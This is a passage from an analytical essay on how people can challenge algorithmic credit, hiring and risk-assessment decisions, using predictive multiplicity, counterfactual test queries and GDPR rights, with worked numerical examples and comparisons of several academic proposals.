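The third kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, which occurs when competing models for the same prediction problem make conflicting predictions. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) defined the term and argued that telling people about such conflicts would help them challenge decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report predictive multiplicity for each applicant. The lender would train several models by the same procedure, varying choices such as the random seed, and count how many would approve the applicant.

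Suppose ten equally accurate models split six to four in favour of refusal. If approval is the correct decision, six models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, four are wrong. A model drawn at random is therefore wrong about this applicant with a probability of at least

min(6/10, 4/10) = 0.4

The 40% applies to the lender's way of picking a model, so it is not the probability that the refusal is wrong. If refusal is correct, the four mistaken models are the ones that would have approved, and the lender used none of them. Getting a probability for the decision itself requires a further assumption, such as that the chance of approval being correct equals the share of models that approve. Under that assumption, the refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong, and a reviewer who goes by the balance of probabilities would uphold it.

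The estimates behind the votes matter as much as the count. With a threshold of 80%, both of these cases produce the same split:

| | Six models estimate | Four models estimate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close case | 79% | 81% | 79.8% |
| Deep disagreement | 55% | 95% | 71% |

In the close case, all ten models rate the applicant as borderline. The lender has to draw the line somewhere, so the refusal is defensible even though another model would have reversed it. In the other case, the models classify the applicant as different kinds of borrower. Further facts could settle which classification is right, so the lender should examine the file before relying on any one model. Freiesleben and colleagues describe both situations but see good prospects for a challenge in either. A challenger should ask for each model's estimate as well as the number of models that would reverse the refusal,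 because the estimates help show which case applies.

Ten models is also a small sample. The share that approves has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 10), or about 15 percentage points, so another ten could easily split evenly. Whoever selects the models can also influence the result. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, searched models that performed within 1% of a reference model. For 12.8% of applicants in a home-equity dataset and 48.5% in the German Credit data, they found at least one that reversed the decision. A single dissenting model is therefore weak evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues propose that the lender draw the models at random, without regard to the applicant's data.

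### Whether too many decisions would become reversible

If any disagreement between models justified a reversal, a lender might have to reconsider a large share of its refusals. The size of that share depends on how often good models disagree. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied such disagreement for RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk that someone will reoffend. They trained 78 similarly accurate points-based models and tested them on 1,881 releases from 2019. Two models drawn at random agreed about a person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed in nearly 70% of cases.

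The remaining 30% or so is still a lot of cases to review, but most were near the threshold, and the splits tended to be lopsided. If two randomly chosen models disagree 9% of the time overall, they disagree about 30% of the time in these cases. With a six-four split, they would disagree about half the time. The models had to meet fairness requirements and could not lower a risk score because of an unfavourable fact. Singh and Castillo suggest that these restrictions may have increased agreement, since earlier studies often found much more conflict.

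Singh and Castillo propose to resolve the doubt in the prisoner's favour by using the lowest score that any of the models gives. They call this a "built-in appeal" because prisoners get the benefit of a successful objection without having to make one. The rule wrongly classified 27.8% of those who did not reoffend as future reoffenders, compared with 43.0% for single models from a similar method. But it missed 31.1% of those who did reoffend, compared with 17.0% for the single models. The system now in use misses 84.3% of reoffenders.

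They defend this trade-off for punitive decisions, where overestimating the risk harms the person being judged. A lender could answer that refusing a loan isn't a punishment and that the lender would bear the losses on bad loans. The rule also becomes more generous as the number of models grows, because each additional model is another chance of a favourable score. A nine-to-one split against an applicant would lead to approval, just as a six-to-four split would.

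A lender could instead send disputed cases to an employee. In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024), 357 online participants preferred a human decision when equally good models disagreed, and disliked both choosing a model at random and ignoring the disagreement. Their preference doesn't show that humans decide better, but an employee can ask for further facts, which the applicant in the second row of the table needs.

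### Letting people test the model

A refused applicant may not trust the count of models because the lender produces it. Huang and Grote and Stewart would let people query the model used to decide their case.

Huang and Grote base this idea on the limits of a single counterfactual. It can expose discrimination if it changes the right characteristic, but it may have to change several at once. An employer's model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, yet accept a white man with the same qualifications. With three yes-or-no characteristics, there are 2³ − 1 = 7 combinations of changes to test, and with six there are 63.

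Even the right counterfactual may not be enough to contest a decision. If Kyle Behm had learned that a better personality score would have got him the job, he would still have had to show that his bipolar disorder had lowered the score and was irrelevant to the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support this, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might not. A counterfactual also can't supply facts that the model ignores, such as the vegan man's thalassemia, and it reveals a clerical error only by luck.

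Huang and Grote would therefore let people choose a limited number of counterfactuals to test, though they don't specify the number. People could rely on any result that points to a forbidden factor, even if a smaller change would also have reversed the decision. Suppose an applicant would have been hired with one more year of experience, but would also have been hired if they were white. The employer could not dismiss the result about race on the grounds that an extra year of experience is a smaller change.

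Stewart proposes detailed rules for a similar right. Anyone harmed by a decision in which an algorithm played a material part could request access within 30 days and submit up to 50 altered versions of their data. For each version, they would receive a score, its uncertainty range and their percentile among applicants, but no information about the model's internals or other people. The provider would have to use the model version that made the decision. If it had not kept that version, a legal presumption would favour the challenger.

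Any of these results would be grounds for an appeal:

- The altered version crosses the pass mark.
- It moves the person by more than 15 percentile points.
- It moves someone within 10 percentile points of the pass mark by more than 5.
- At least three changes have effects that fit a known pattern of discrimination.

The provider would then have to justify the difference. It could not avoid this by saying, as Uber did in Amsterdam, that an employee made the final decision. Stewart presents the thresholds as a starting point for regulators and concedes that the estimate of ordinary random variation, 2 to 5 percentile points, comes from informal testing.

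Stewart's example is Maria, a 58-year-old engineer whose job application scores 0.42 when the pass mark is 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71, which is strong evidence that her age affected the result. Changing her name from Maria Gonzalez to Michael Gordon raises it only to 0.58, so the name affected her score but not the outcome. Replacing older technologies on her CV with newer ones raises it to 0.69, but this is weaker evidence of unfairness because an employer may have good reason to want the newer skills. Stewart accepts that the parties will argue about which changes should be irrelevant and leaves that decision to whoever hears the appeal.

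In a test query, people can only change facts that the model takes into account. Stewart imagines a tenant whom screening software rejects because of an earlier eviction. If the eviction was the landlord's retaliation for a complaint but the software has no field for the reason, no query can show that the reason should matter. The tenant would have to submit it as an overlooked fact, so a right to query the model can't replace a right to present evidence.

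### How the proposals differ

| | What the challenger receives | Who chooses the questions | What counts as winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freiesleben and colleagues | Recorded data, some test queries, the split between models, a chance to submit new facts | The challenger chooses the queries; chance selects the models | A reversal, because the decision breaks the lender's own standard |
| Huang and Grote | A limited number of test queries and expert help | The challenger, with a case worker | A review, because an error is a serious possibility |
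| Stewart | Scores and percentiles for up to 50 altered versions | The challenger, with a standard set of tests from the regulator | An appeal in which the provider must justify the difference |

Freiesleben and colleagues set the most ambitious goal, but they assume a lender that wants to correct its mistakes. They do not say who should provide the evidence or who should mediate when the two sides have opposing interests. Stewart's rules are better suited to a lender that resists, because they cover missing records and unjustified differences. The two proposals would work well together, because a challenger could use queries to find an error and then use the lender's own standard to argue that the error requires a reversal.

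### Copying the model and gaming it

Lenders can object that enough answers would let someone copy their model. Stewart replies that 50 queries cover less than 1% of the possibilities in a system with 10 to 50 inputs. That is reassuring for a complicated model but not for a weighted sum. In the example of the refused loan, the score is 20. Adding one thousand to income raises it to 20.5, adding a year of credit history raises it to 22, and adding one thousand to debt lowers it to 19.6. These three queries reveal all three weights. A weighted sum with 40 numerical inputs would need only 40 queries.

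The lender could make its model harder to copy by rounding the scores, but this would also hide small effects from the challenger. It could also publish a simple model, as SCHUFA did, and would then have no secret model to protect.

Applicants might also use the answers to improve their scores without becoming more creditworthy. Huang and Grote worry that privileged people would be best at this, which could increase inequality. Stewart points out that civil rights groups in the United States have sent matched applicants to landlords since 1968 without widespread gaming. The comparison is imperfect because those testers don't want the flat, while a refused borrower can use what they learned to apply again. For fraud detection, where the danger of gaming is greatest, Stewart would give access only through licensed representatives or regulators, so drivers whom Uber accuses of fraud would depend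 on someone else to ask their questions.

Some of Stewart's safeguards conflict with the right. One would limit people to ten queries a month across all their applications, so using all 50 would take five months, although Stewart expects testing to take days or weeks. Another would flag groups of applicants who submit identical series of tests. This would include applicants who use the regulator's standard tests, which are the same for everyone, and union members whose union helps them with testing.

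The provider can also cheat, by giving harmless answers in test mode while continuing to discriminate in real decisions. Stewart proposes unannounced audits, records of any difference between the two modes, and penalties. If the model is small enough, a cryptographic proof that the answers came from the model the provider committed to would protect against this more directly.

### Cost and expertise

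Stewart estimates demand from disputes over credit reports. The 200 million credit users in the United States file roughly 8 million a year, a rate of 4%, and each costs $5 to $10 to handle. At that rate, a lender with 100,000 refusals would receive 4,000 requests and pay at most $40,000. This estimate is probably too low. Most credit users have not just been refused a loan, and those who have are more likely to complain. The cost of checking an entry in a credit report also doesn't include keeping old models in working order or hearing appeals.

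Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that training several models that each meet standards of fairness could also be a burden. They answer that it may be questionable whether a lender that can't support a challenge should automate the decision at all. Their answer is persuasive for a mortgage or a dismissal, but for a phone contract worth €10 a month, like the one in the Dun & Bradstreet case, showing people their data and letting them correct it may be proportionate.

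The right would achieve little if only experts could use it. Huang and Grote compare an applicant to a patient with headaches who can't tell which recent change in their life is relevant. A good doctor asks about the relevant changes, and a case worker who knew the model and earlier disputes could do the same for the applicant. Huang and Grote don't say who would employ the case workers, and one who worked for the lender would have divided loyalties.

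Stewart proposes that the system run 10 to 15 standard tests for characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability, then report the results in plain language. People would only have to request the tests and read the report. Publicly funded services would help with harder cases, and Stewart concedes that most people may need professional help to challenge a decision effectively.

### How much of this the GDPR already grants

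According to Freiesleben and colleagues, people in the EU arguably have rights to all this evidence already. The claim is strongest for recorded data, which people can obtain and have corrected. It is also fairly strong for overlooked facts, because Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets people express their point of view and demand human intervention. But that provision covers only fully automated decisions and sets no standard for how much weight the reviewer must give a new fact.

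The case for test queries is weaker. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that providers could report how far different data would have changed a result, and the Wiesbaden court ordered SCHUFA to do so. But the provider runs those tests, and neither ruling gives people a right to submit their own queries. An applicant could still cite the rulings when asking the lender to test a particular change.

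The claim is weakest for predictive multiplicity. Freiesleben and colleagues rely on a broad reading of the right to an explanation and on recital 71, which calls for appropriate statistical procedures and measures to minimise errors. The recital isn't binding by itself, and the Court of Justice defined the explanation as an account of the procedure "actually applied". Nine models that the lender never used are not part of that procedure, and a lender that trained only one model has no disagreement between models to report. German applicants would probably need a new law to obtain a count of how many models disagreed, because the count bears on how sound the scoring model is, and the Federal Court of Justice has ruled that the GDPR doesn't entitle them to information about soundness.
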